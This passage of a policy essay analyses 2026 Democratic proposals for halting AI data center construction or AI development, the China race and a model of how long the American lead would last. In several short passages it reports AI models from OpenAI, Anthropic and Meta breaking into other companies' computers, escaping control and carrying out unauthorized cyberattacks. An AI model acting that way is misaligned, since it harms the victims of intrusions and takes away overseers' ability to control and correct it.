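Household costs are Ocasio-Cortez's most concrete complaint. In early March, large technology companies pledged at the White House to pay for the power their data centers use. She said she wanted the pledge to succeed, but that people were not seeing its effect in their bills. Whether data centers are raising those bills depends on the region and utility. Even where they are, a halt may be more than is needed. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), agrees that AI companies should not pass infrastructure costs on to ordinary customers, but would make developers pay them directly and let construction continue.

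Sanders also warned reporters in March that, according to leading scientists, AI could soon surpass human intelligence, operate beyond human control and threaten the survival of the human race. The bill cites AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. If that is even roughly right, this risk outweighs all the sponsors' other concerns, and a real reduction in it would easily justify a few years of lost growth.

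However, a halt to construction would do less to reduce this danger than to hold down electricity bills. It would keep new sites from adding to demand on the grid, but existing data centers could still train more capable models, and existing models could keep replacing workers and producing deepfakes. Most of the benefits the sponsors promise would come from the laws required to end the halt, and the halt is mainly a way to force Congress to write those laws.

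### From halting construction to halting development

Sanders (2026) made a more direct demand in an August 10 letter to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, telling them to "pause AI development" and "stop building machines that humans cannot control". An OpenAI model had recently broken into another company's computers, and Anthropic and Meta had then reported that their own models had escaped control in similar ways. Scientists had also used AI to create new viruses. Sanders warned that if the companies did nothing, he and his Senate colleagues would act.

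Sanders reminded the three men that their companies had each promised to stop under some conditions. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its safety procedures. OpenAI and Meta had made their promises conditional on a "critical" level of capability or risk, and Sanders declared that AI had reached it. The companies define those levels themselves, so they could dispute that. It is harder for them to dismiss his point that their own top scientists had called for a "pause button". He was probably referring to AI workers' request that Washington help plan a slowdown, which Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

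A halt to construction limits how many chips a company can add, but not what it may do with the chips it has, as a halt to development would. Suppose a company already runs a gigawatt of H100s. In 100 days they could perform about 2.4 × 10^27 operations, roughly 70 times as many as the 10,000-chip run described earlier. The moratorium bill would allow this, since the company wouldn't need to build anything, and better methods would let it get more from the same chips each year. Under a pause in development, the company could finish its half-built data centers and use them to serve customers, but it could not train a more powerful model.

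If the danger is a system that nobody can control, the development pause addresses it more directly than a construction pause, but it is much harder to enforce. Inspectors can easily see whether a data center is being built, but one that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is running an old model. To tell them apart, the government would need experts with access to the companies' computers.

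On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced Sanders's next proposal, a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose this. The plan, set out in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most capable systems throughout their development. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

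The September proposal also has a more workable way to end the pause than the moratorium bill. The same law would impose the pause and create an agency that could end it, so Congress would not have to pass a second law. But a president without a majority in Congress could still appoint people who would end the pause quickly, or prolong it by leaving the agency without leaders.

Ocasio-Cortez has not publicly joined Sanders's call to halt AI. When Axios asked about it for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, her chief of staff pointed to her work on the data center bill and declined to comment. Fetterman's attack in August on a pause in development was therefore aimed at Sanders's position, and it would be unfair to assume that she shares it. Sanders continued to press for a halt in a Senate speech on December 1. He conceded that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but said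 he would "rather be safe than sorry", Giella reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

### Two answers on China

The moratorium bill addresses Fetterman's objection about China with an export ban. As soon as the bill became law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to block sales of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires Congress to pass. The ban would apply to equipment for AI data centers or for training or running AI models at scale, and would also cover resale between foreign countries and transfers within a country. Sanders's office argued in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the ban would stop a global race to be first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build an AI "that destroys the planet".

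The company in the Pennsylvania example might have 70,000 new chips in a warehouse, bought for its second hall. It could not install them there or in any other American AI data center, because that would be an upgrade. It also could not sell them to a developer in China, Britain or Japan, because no country has all the required laws on product approval, shared wealth, union labor and local consent. The United States itself would not qualify when the ban began. The export ban would therefore apply at first to practically the whole world, including allies, and would continue for each country until that country passed comparable laws, even if the American halt had ended by then.

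The export ban is a more serious answer to Fetterman's criticism than he acknowledges in his posts. The earlier calculation of how long the American lead would last was based on Chinese developers continuing at full speed. If the ban slowed them to a fraction g of that speed, the lead after t months would be L − (g − f)t, where L is still the starting lead and f the American pace. With a seven-month lead and American progress at half speed, the lead would last 14 months without the ban, but about 23 months if the ban cut Chinese progress to 80% of full speed. If the ban slowed China as much as the halt slowed the United States, the lead would not shrink.

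The effect might not be so large. Washington already restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, so the ban would add less there than in countries that now buy them freely, and China can make some chips of its own. The bill also covers only transfers of hardware, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in an American data center over the internet, a gap that McCormick's Remote Access Security Act is meant to close. The two proposals would work better together than alone, although Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez disagree with McCormick about data center construction.

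Sanders's other answer is an agreement with China, but the moratorium bill does not direct anyone to negotiate one. He has pursued the idea separately. In late April he brought American and Chinese researchers together to discuss how the two countries could cooperate on the threat from AI, as reported in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). At that event he called it "a good start" that AI safety would be on the agenda when Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, according to Responsible Statecraft. The September proposal would go further by making it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, an essay published the same day, Sanders wrote that a superintelligent AI outside human control would be a problem for humanity, whichever country built it.

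Sanders's case depends heavily on the agreement he hopes for, because the statements cited in his moratorium bill support that agreement much better than they support the bill. The bill cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to show that industry leaders favor a pause, but both men said they would support slowing down if other countries did too. The open letter of March 2023, which the bill also quotes, called for a pause in training that would last at least six months and include "all key actors". Neither the two men nor the letter endorsed an open-ended halt to construction in one country.

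## Where other Democrats stand

At the end of August 2026, Ocasio-Cortez and her 14 cosponsors made up about 7% of House Democrats. Judged only by support for their bill, Fetterman's complaint that the party has become "anti-AI" is badly exaggerated. But that count leaves out any member who wants a halt to construction without the bill's conditions on union labor and shared wealth, and many Democrats who would let construction continue still want strict rules for AI companies.

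A year earlier, Fetterman would have had less to object to. In September 2025, Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025) reported that the party was working on a message about lost jobs and wider economic divides but had few details on how to help displaced workers. Democrats had done little to regulate AI when they controlled Congress. Axios later reported that when Sanders endorsed a data center moratorium that December, most of the Democrats reporters asked rejected it.

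### Support for a construction halt

Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*, published on May 29, 2026, profiled five progressives who were openly challenging the industry: Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Representative Ro Khanna of California, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, and Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine. The profile describes only Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez as advocates of a moratorium. Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, called data centers largely "extractive" but did not ask for a halt. He proposed that the government hire a million Americans for public works and technical training, as protection against automation. Warren had investigated how data centers affect electricity bills, and that week she proposed taxing them and the AI companies. Platner had not yet published an AI platform.

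In May, only a minority of even the party's most vocal AI critics supported a halt. Warren's tax would raise more money if there were more data centers, so it is odd to call it a plan to stop them.

A month later, the halt gained its most powerful supporter, Frank Pallone of New Jersey. He is the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most energy and technology bills, including the moratorium bill. On June 24, as a subcommittee prepared to vote on modest measures to protect electricity customers, he said Congress should answer the "political groundswell" against data centers with a moratorium (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). This surprised his colleagues, and a week later *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the idea was winning little support from many of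 them.

Pallone explained his position in a July interview for *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026). Half a dozen towns in his district had recently imposed moratoriums or rejected large projects, and local governments kept sending him resolutions against data centers. He talked about electricity prices, a strained grid, and air and water pollution. Someone enthusiastic about AI could share all of these concerns, since they don't involve the fear of uncontrollable AI that Sanders puts near the center of his case.

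By then he had also softened his position. He said that if he became chair, he would first seek federal rules to limit pollution, govern where data centers can go, and protect people who pay electricity bills, with a moratorium as a fallback. His staff had spent four months questioning companies such as Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon about their energy use and their dealings with communities.

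Trump could veto a moratorium, which weakens the threat. Pallone may have more leverage over preemption of state AI laws, which AI companies have long sought. A preemption bill would normally go through Energy and Commerce. With Democrats taking the House in January, Pallone is in line to decide whether it advances and what the companies must accept in return.

In October Representative Summer Lee, whose district includes part of Pittsburgh and who has cosponsored the moratorium bill, made a different argument at a Carnegie Mellon University conference on AI infrastructure. Deto (2026), in *Summer Lee wants a pause on new data centers*, reports that she said leading on AI "doesn't mean building more data centers at any cost". She described growing up in the Mon Valley, the steel-making region southeast of the city, where heavy industry polluted working-class communities and did not bring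 lasting investment. She worries that data centers will do the same.

Braddock, where Fetterman was mayor for 13 years, is in the same valley. He and Lee both invoke the decline of steel, but he fears that western Pennsylvania will lose out on another great industry, while she fears that the industry will come and leave little but pollution. Neither fear has much to do with China. Lee's could be justified even if a national halt would help Chinese developers, and Congress would then have to weigh the two harms.

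On November 17, two weeks after the midterms, the environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference outside the Capitol where House Democrats called for a national moratorium and urged Congress to pass the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill. The Times Republican names two sitting members, Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine, and two newly elected ones, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan. McGovern said the White House was "asleep at the switch" on AI. Pingree, like Pallone, talked mainly about energy prices, the grid, pollution and health.

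There are only four names, but two belong to members with some influence. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which bills reach the House floor. Pingree is in line to chair the panel that writes the Interior Department's budget. But Rules chairs usually act for their party's leaders, so if McGovern became chair, he would be unlikely to bring up a moratorium that those leaders don't want.

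Some Democrats would restrict data center construction only in certain places. That same day, Political Wire's *Democrats Want to Ban Data Centers On Federal Lands* (2026) cited a ProPublica report that a dozen Democrats in Congress wanted to limit or ban data centers on public land. ProPublica had earlier reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who called a moratorium a "surrender flag" in March, had tens of millions of dollars invested in AI companies. Under a ban on public land, developers could still build on private land, where most American data centers are.

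### Rules without a halt

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who called the moratorium "idiocy" in March, gave the same reason as Fetterman for opposing it. "A data center moratorium simply means China is going to move quicker," he told Axios, in remarks that the Latin Times reprinted. He also called the idea of putting the genie back in the bottle a "ridiculous premise." Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and his state has more data centers than any other, so he has both security and local economic reasons to hold this view.

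Warner does want AI rules. In November 2025, he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. The bill would give Congress better data on layoffs than the moratorium's sponsors have, but it would not prevent the layoffs.

Sam Liccardo, whose California district also includes part of Silicon Valley, has a more detailed plan. In his February op-ed, he proposed offering AI companies the speed they want most in exchange for things the public needs. Congress would create a single permitting process for AI data centers and their grid connections. It would fast-track companies that build their own small power grids or pay for the extra lines and batteries their sites require. It would also let them buy industrial-scale renewable power directly and restore tax incentives for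 energy storage. For workers, he wants tax credits for employers who help universities design courses, or who fund apprenticeships and hire from them.

Liccardo's plan would use the building boom to fix problems older than AI, such as slow permitting and a shortage of electricians. Paying for some transmission lines would cost a developer little compared with the savings from finishing a billion-dollar project a year sooner. As with McCormick's covenant, the difficulty is local bargaining power, since a single federal process is faster partly because fewer people can say no. Liccardo says the terms must protect communities, but he does not explain who would enforce them if a town and a developer disagreed.

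The party's leaders have also declined to support a halt. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in June that a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment". Chuck Schumer, his Senate counterpart, told union officials on July 14 that his caucus wanted data centers to pay their fair share, "but we have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" Kathy Castor of Florida, a senior member of Pallone's committee, said that she understood his position but that Congress couldn't just stop everything.

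Castor's alternative to a halt is modest. She cosponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which the committee approved unanimously in July. According to Siegel, it would only require states to consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure they need. States could still reject the standard. Democrats called the bill a good first step, and Republicans hoped it would show voters that they were listening.

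On AI models, as opposed to data centers, Democrats have mostly disagreed with one another about whether federal law should preempt state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said the draft she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte would address threats to security and jobs "without smothering American innovation". A commission of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer refused to support it the day it came out because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union objected to the draft's three-year override of state laws. Lieu said his commission spoke only for itself and would have its own framework ready for Jeffries by the end of the year.

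In July Lieu introduced a bipartisan bill that would require a "kill switch" for AI models but wouldn't slow construction. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This power would be useless against a model that had copied itself beyond the company's control, but it would let officials act quickly while the company could still turn the model off.

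Other proposals are narrower. Senator Adam Schiff of California wants a law guaranteeing that a human keeps full discretion over the use of AI weapons, according to PYMNTS, and another requiring companies to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. In Illinois, Democrats wrote a bill that requires AI developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. It passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes, despite a threat from Trump. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," its sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026). Such an audit can catch a company violating its own policies, but a company with weak policies could pass easily.

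Some criticism of these Democrats comes from people to their left who are hostile to AI companies but don't favor a pause. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue that "mass panic" is a bad setting for making policy and that the government could use existing laws. They suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are spending investors' money so quickly, and that an agreement among those companies to slow down would amount to a cartel.

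### New York and Pennsylvania

Democratic governors have had to make decisions that members of Congress can put off. Kathy Hochul's July 2026 measure in New York stops the state from issuing new permits for hyperscale data centers for one year while her administration works out how to protect electricity customers and the environment. It is much narrower than the federal bill because it leaves out smaller sites and does not by itself halt projects that already have permits. It will expire in the summer of 2027 unless the state extends it, so developers at least have a date to plan around.

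Josh Shapiro's executive order of August 18 restricts new projects in Pennsylvania but lets developers build if they meet the state's terms. In his February budget address, he said developers should bring their own power or pay for it, deal openly with communities, hire local workers and conserve water. In return, they would get faster permits. This is close to the covenant that McCormick proposed in July, except that the state would set the terms. A governor's order binds state agencies but cannot change local zoning, and a later governor can revoke it.

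The order was a sharp change of tone for Shapiro, who in June 2025 had celebrated Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on data centers in the state. By August 2026, his administration was denouncing "irresponsible" data centers, Axios reported. His Republican opponent in the November election, Stacy Garrity, had gone further and supported a pause. JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, had also revoked the data center tax breaks he once favored.

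A developer with its own power plant, a willing town and an excellent plan for water should be able to go ahead in Pennsylvania, but in New York it still has to wait a year to get a permit for a hyperscale site. Under Shapiro's approach, the country therefore gives up less compute for each community protected, provided that the state enforces its terms. Hochul's approach gives officials time to write rules before more projects arrive, which matters because a data center is nearly impossible to move once it is built. But very strict conditions can stop construction as effectively as a moratorium.

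Pallone compared his plan with Hochul's and said they were "kind of both saying the same thing". Both want similar rules, but Pallone's plan lets developers keep building while the government writes them, and Hochul's makes developers wait. That difference would be very large if the rules took three years.

### The 2028 candidates

After Sanders called in August for a pause in AI development, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they supported his call, backed a moratorium on AI data centers, and worried that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI.

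Only one of them answered the first question directly, and none embraced Sanders's proposal. About half did not respond, including former Vice President Kamala Harris, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing Sanders. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he said. He wanted faster permits and wanted large technology companies to pay for grid upgrades.

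Several others responded by discussing easier issues. Senators Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Cory Booker of New Jersey pointed to a bill that would make data centers pay their own energy costs. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said there should be "no data centers in communities that don't want them". That would give communities a veto and could halt construction in much of the country. Only Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna supported a construction pause. Khanna limited his to three presidential battlegrounds, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where he said companies had forced data centers on communities. In May he had not wanted a halt anywhere.

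The most interesting reply on China came from Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, whose office sent Axios an essay about his recent trip to Silicon Valley. He wrote that he saw very few "American values", as opposed to "Chinese values", guiding AI development there. This directly challenges Fetterman's warning about living under China's rules, because an American lead is worth less if the companies that hold it don't share the values it is supposed to protect. The lead is still worth something, because Congress can pass laws that bind OpenAI but not a company in Hangzhou.

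The other half may have stayed silent because they feared AI donors, feared voters or were unsure what they thought. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, suggested that they were waiting for the midterm results. He thought the caution was a mistake and imagined Vice President JD Vance endorsing a data center moratorium before most Democrats did. The survey gives little support to the idea that anti-AI feeling dominates the party, since politicians who are sure that their voters want a halt, and who agree with them, are usually willing to say so.

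### AI money

The day after she presented the moratorium bill in March, Ocasio-Cortez proposed that politicians, "especially Dems", pledge not to take AI money. She wrote on X that the industry was buying influence ahead of the midterms and that Democrats who accepted its money would lose the public's trust. "Their money will end up being toxic anyway," she added in a post quoted by Fox News. Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state representative running for Congress, enthusiastically agreed.

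Her post did not define AI money. It could mean donations from company executives or from anyone who works in the industry. It is also unclear whether a pledge would cover super PACs, which receive the largest sums. These political groups can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. They spend the money themselves, so a Democratic candidate would have nothing to return and could keep the pledge while still benefiting from millions of dollars in AI-funded advertising.

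Sanders introduced a bill to abolish super PACs, Khanna cosponsored the House version, and Sanders asked Democrats to refuse help from such groups, especially those linked to AI, according to Axios. In 2010, a federal appeals court struck down limits on donations to independent groups, so his bill would face a serious challenge in court even if it passed.

The donors also disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes state laws it considers burdensome, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York who had sponsored an AI safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. A strict pledge would rule out help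 from both sides, and would probably hurt Democrats like Bores if they were the only ones to sign it.

Ocasio-Cortez's suspicion resembles Fetterman's claim that the Chinese Communist Party drives the opposition to data centers, because both attribute an opponent's position to someone else's influence. Hers has a firmer basis, since federal filings show much of what AI donors spend and on whom. But a politician who receives a donation may hold a view for other reasons. Liccardo represents many people who work in technology and could easily have opposed a halt without donations from their employers.

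### From March to December

Three days after the midterms, Reuters reported that Democrats planned to introduce many bills on AI systems and data center development in January 2027 (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Senate Democrats were soon debating how to set guardrails quickly, and one senator proposed a select committee, a temporary panel for a single subject (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). On December 1, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the midterms had given the party a mandate for guardrails and that it could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio is planning a single large bill on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy.

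Democrats' reasons for regulating AI have also moved beyond jobs and inequality. In early December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) linked the party's plans to AI models that had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and to the fear that AI might escape human control. That same week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. Democrats who want to stop that smuggling are trying to limit China's computing power, regardless of their views on new data centers in the United States.

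Van Hollen moved especially far. In August his office answered a question about pausing AI by citing a bill on energy costs. After the midterms he challenged Schumer for majority leader. O'Rourke (2026), a former Democratic congressman from Texas who wants tougher action, writes that Van Hollen campaigned on liability for AI developers and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Most of the caucus voted to keep Schumer, who had refused to oppose data centers, as leader. Senators pick their leaders for many reasons, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on AI.

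Trump will also limit what the new majority can do. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). An AI kill switch has a better chance than most of the Democrats' ideas. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce until January, said in October that he supported one for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

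"Anti-AI" fairly describes Sanders's wish to halt development, and Van Hollen's proposed ban would also stop one important kind of AI research. Lee, McGovern and Pingree take the narrower position of opposing new data centers for now, while Pallone would prefer to regulate them. Warren and Murphy distrust the companies. The label does not fit Warner or Liccardo at all, and the presidential hopefuls who kept quiet gave Fetterman no position to attack. Between March and December, support for a construction halt spread from two well-known progressives to a few senior House Democrats, but it remained a minority view. Support for regulating AI grew much faster. By December nearly the whole party supported it, including Fetterman, who had done so in his October op-ed.

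## Would a pause cost the United States its lead?

Fetterman is right that a long enough halt to American construction would end the country's lead over China. On current figures, each year without growth in American compute would shorten that lead by four or five months, if methods kept improving at the usual pace. The lead is probably between three and seven months, so a one-year halt could erase anywhere from about two-thirds of it to all of it.

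### How long the lead is

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests. China's strongest models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the strongest American models are closed. Comparing open and closed models therefore gives a fair idea of the gap between the two countries.

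*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes this comparison using an index that combines many tests of general ability. On December 3 the leading open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

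The 93-day figure depends partly on the date of the comparison. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day afterward because no better open-weight model appeared. Raschka also counts only models that the public can use. American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the real lead longer, but Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

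The research group Epoch AI gets similar results with its own index of general capability. Its *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months for the first part of 2026. Epoch AI compares the gap in index points to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most users would notice a difference of that size, but a country that far behind would still have AI.

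The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index built from cybersecurity tests and found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put two slightly older Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

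Part of the difference between three months and seven may come from whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the general scores probably make Chinese models look somewhat closer to American ones than they are. The six-to-eight-month lead mentioned on the *All-In* podcast in June is therefore a little long for general ability but about right for hacking.

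Even a seven-month lead offers limited protection. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It could not do the same to Chrome. The American lead gave defenders some months to prepare, but it did not keep the capability from attackers, because anyone can download GLM-5.3.

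### Chips, power and construction plans

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

These shares count chips by location, but Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, estimates this remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a million H100s need about 1.4 gigawatts, so Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of more than one of the largest American sites. The forecast dates from October, before Washington tightened its rules.

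American compute is also divided among many companies and uses. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, three leading American labs together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. On average, each had 7–10%, about as much as all of China. Chinese developers also share China's supply, so a top American lab probably has several times the compute of a top Chinese one.

Individual sites differ even more. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a campus in Inner Mongolia run by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. The campus is among the largest AI data centers in China and can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI computers. It has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, partly because Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. Cottier and Bye expect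 the campus to stay far behind until at least 2028.

China's advantage is electricity, of which it generates more than twice as much as the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge power buildout that could help China narrow the AI gap. With plentiful power, a company can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, if it can get enough. For now, China is short of chips, while American developers often have to wait for power. If the supply of Chinese chips improved, Chinese companies could probably install chips faster than American companies could.

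China's construction plans are large but hard to verify. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that the government plans to invest $532 billion over five years. If the target uses the same precision as the H100 figure given earlier, 9,800 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second) would equal nearly 10 million H100s. Hart also mentions a reported plan by the Chinese developer DeepSeek to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia.

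A government target is weak evidence of what companies will build. Federal Reserve staff (2026) had too little information to include China in a chart of planned AI clusters through 2030, and they treated their figures for China's existing systems as lower bounds. Nobody outside China can say with confidence how fast its compute is growing, and much of Fetterman's argument depends on that rate.

### How much progress depends on new buildings

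In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations each.

The working hall in the earlier Pennsylvania example could perform that many operations in about six weeks, so the moratorium bill would not stop its owner from training another model of this size. The word "most" leaves room for a few larger models. The total is small even though it includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic confirmed the total includes this stage.

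Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without a better starting point. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of their training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning also uses chips, but a company can use the ones it already has.

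*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability about sixfold a year. The paper places models from different years on a single scale of ability, although they had often taken different tests, and compares how much compute developers needed to reach the same level. At that rate, a data center that received no new chips could do the work of six such centers after one year and 36 after two.

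These gains also depend on compute, however, because researchers need chips to find and test new methods. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examine how much a compute shortage would slow progress in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure an AI agent's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take a person. Assuming that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, they derive that growth in this measure must be proportional to growth in compute. If so, a halt in compute growth would eventually stop progress from better algorithms as well as from more compute. But their model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up their own development through better software alone, and that assumption now looks less safe.

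Barnett (2025) gives a reason to expect a smaller effect. He estimated how much compute it took to invent each of 36 methods used in two advanced models. Researchers could have invented about half of them with no more than eight H100s. A company with 70,000 chips could continue that kind of work for a long time.

Other methods show their value only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient might make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If American training runs stopped growing, researchers would find fewer such methods and benefit less from them.

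During a halt, customers would also compete with researchers for a fixed supply of chips, and demand is already growing faster than supply. Epoch AI found that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are often much better at running models than their basic speed suggests, so companies would miss part of this improvement under the bill's ban on upgrades. They could protect their research by raising prices or rationing use, but they would then have less revenue to fund it.

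### How long it would last

Suppose that better algorithms multiply what each country can do with a given chip by six every year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and that each country's compute also triples every year. The tripling is an assumption. Bogaart and colleagues report that the compute added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but there is no reliable figure for China alone. Together, the two gains would multiply each country's capability, measured by the compute it would have needed with the old methods, by 18 every year.

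Natural logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Let *a* = ln 6 (about 1.79) be the yearly gain from algorithms and *c* = ln 3 (about 1.10) the yearly gain from compute. A lead of *L* years is then worth (*a* + *c*)*L*. If American compute stops growing, both countries still gain *a* each year, but only China gains *c*. The lead therefore shrinks by *c* a year and disappears after (*a* + *c*)*L*/*c* years, or about 2.6 times *L*. A three-month lead would last about 8 months, and a seven-month lead about 18.

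This is the earlier calculation of how long the lead would last, with an estimate in place of the unknown f. Freezing compute would cut American progress to a/(a + c), or 62% of its normal pace, so a year-long freeze would shorten the lead by about four and a half months. If compute normally grew 2.5-fold instead of threefold, the loss would be about four months. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithms' share of progress at perhaps 60% or 80%, so 62% is at the cautious end of that range. At 80%, the two leads would last 15 and 35 months.

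The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| What happens | A three-month lead lasts | A seven-month lead lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American progress stops completely | 3 months | 7 months |
| American compute stops growing; China's triples each year | 8 months | 18 months |
| American compute grows normally for one more year, then stops | 20 months | 30 months |
| American companies' compute doubles each year through sites abroad | 21 months | 50 months |
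| American compute stops growing; China's only doubles each year | 13 months | 29 months |

The top row shows the extreme case of Whitfill and colleagues' argument, in which algorithmic progress stops along with construction. Progress could hardly stop immediately, since researchers would still have all their current chips, but this case could become more realistic after several years.

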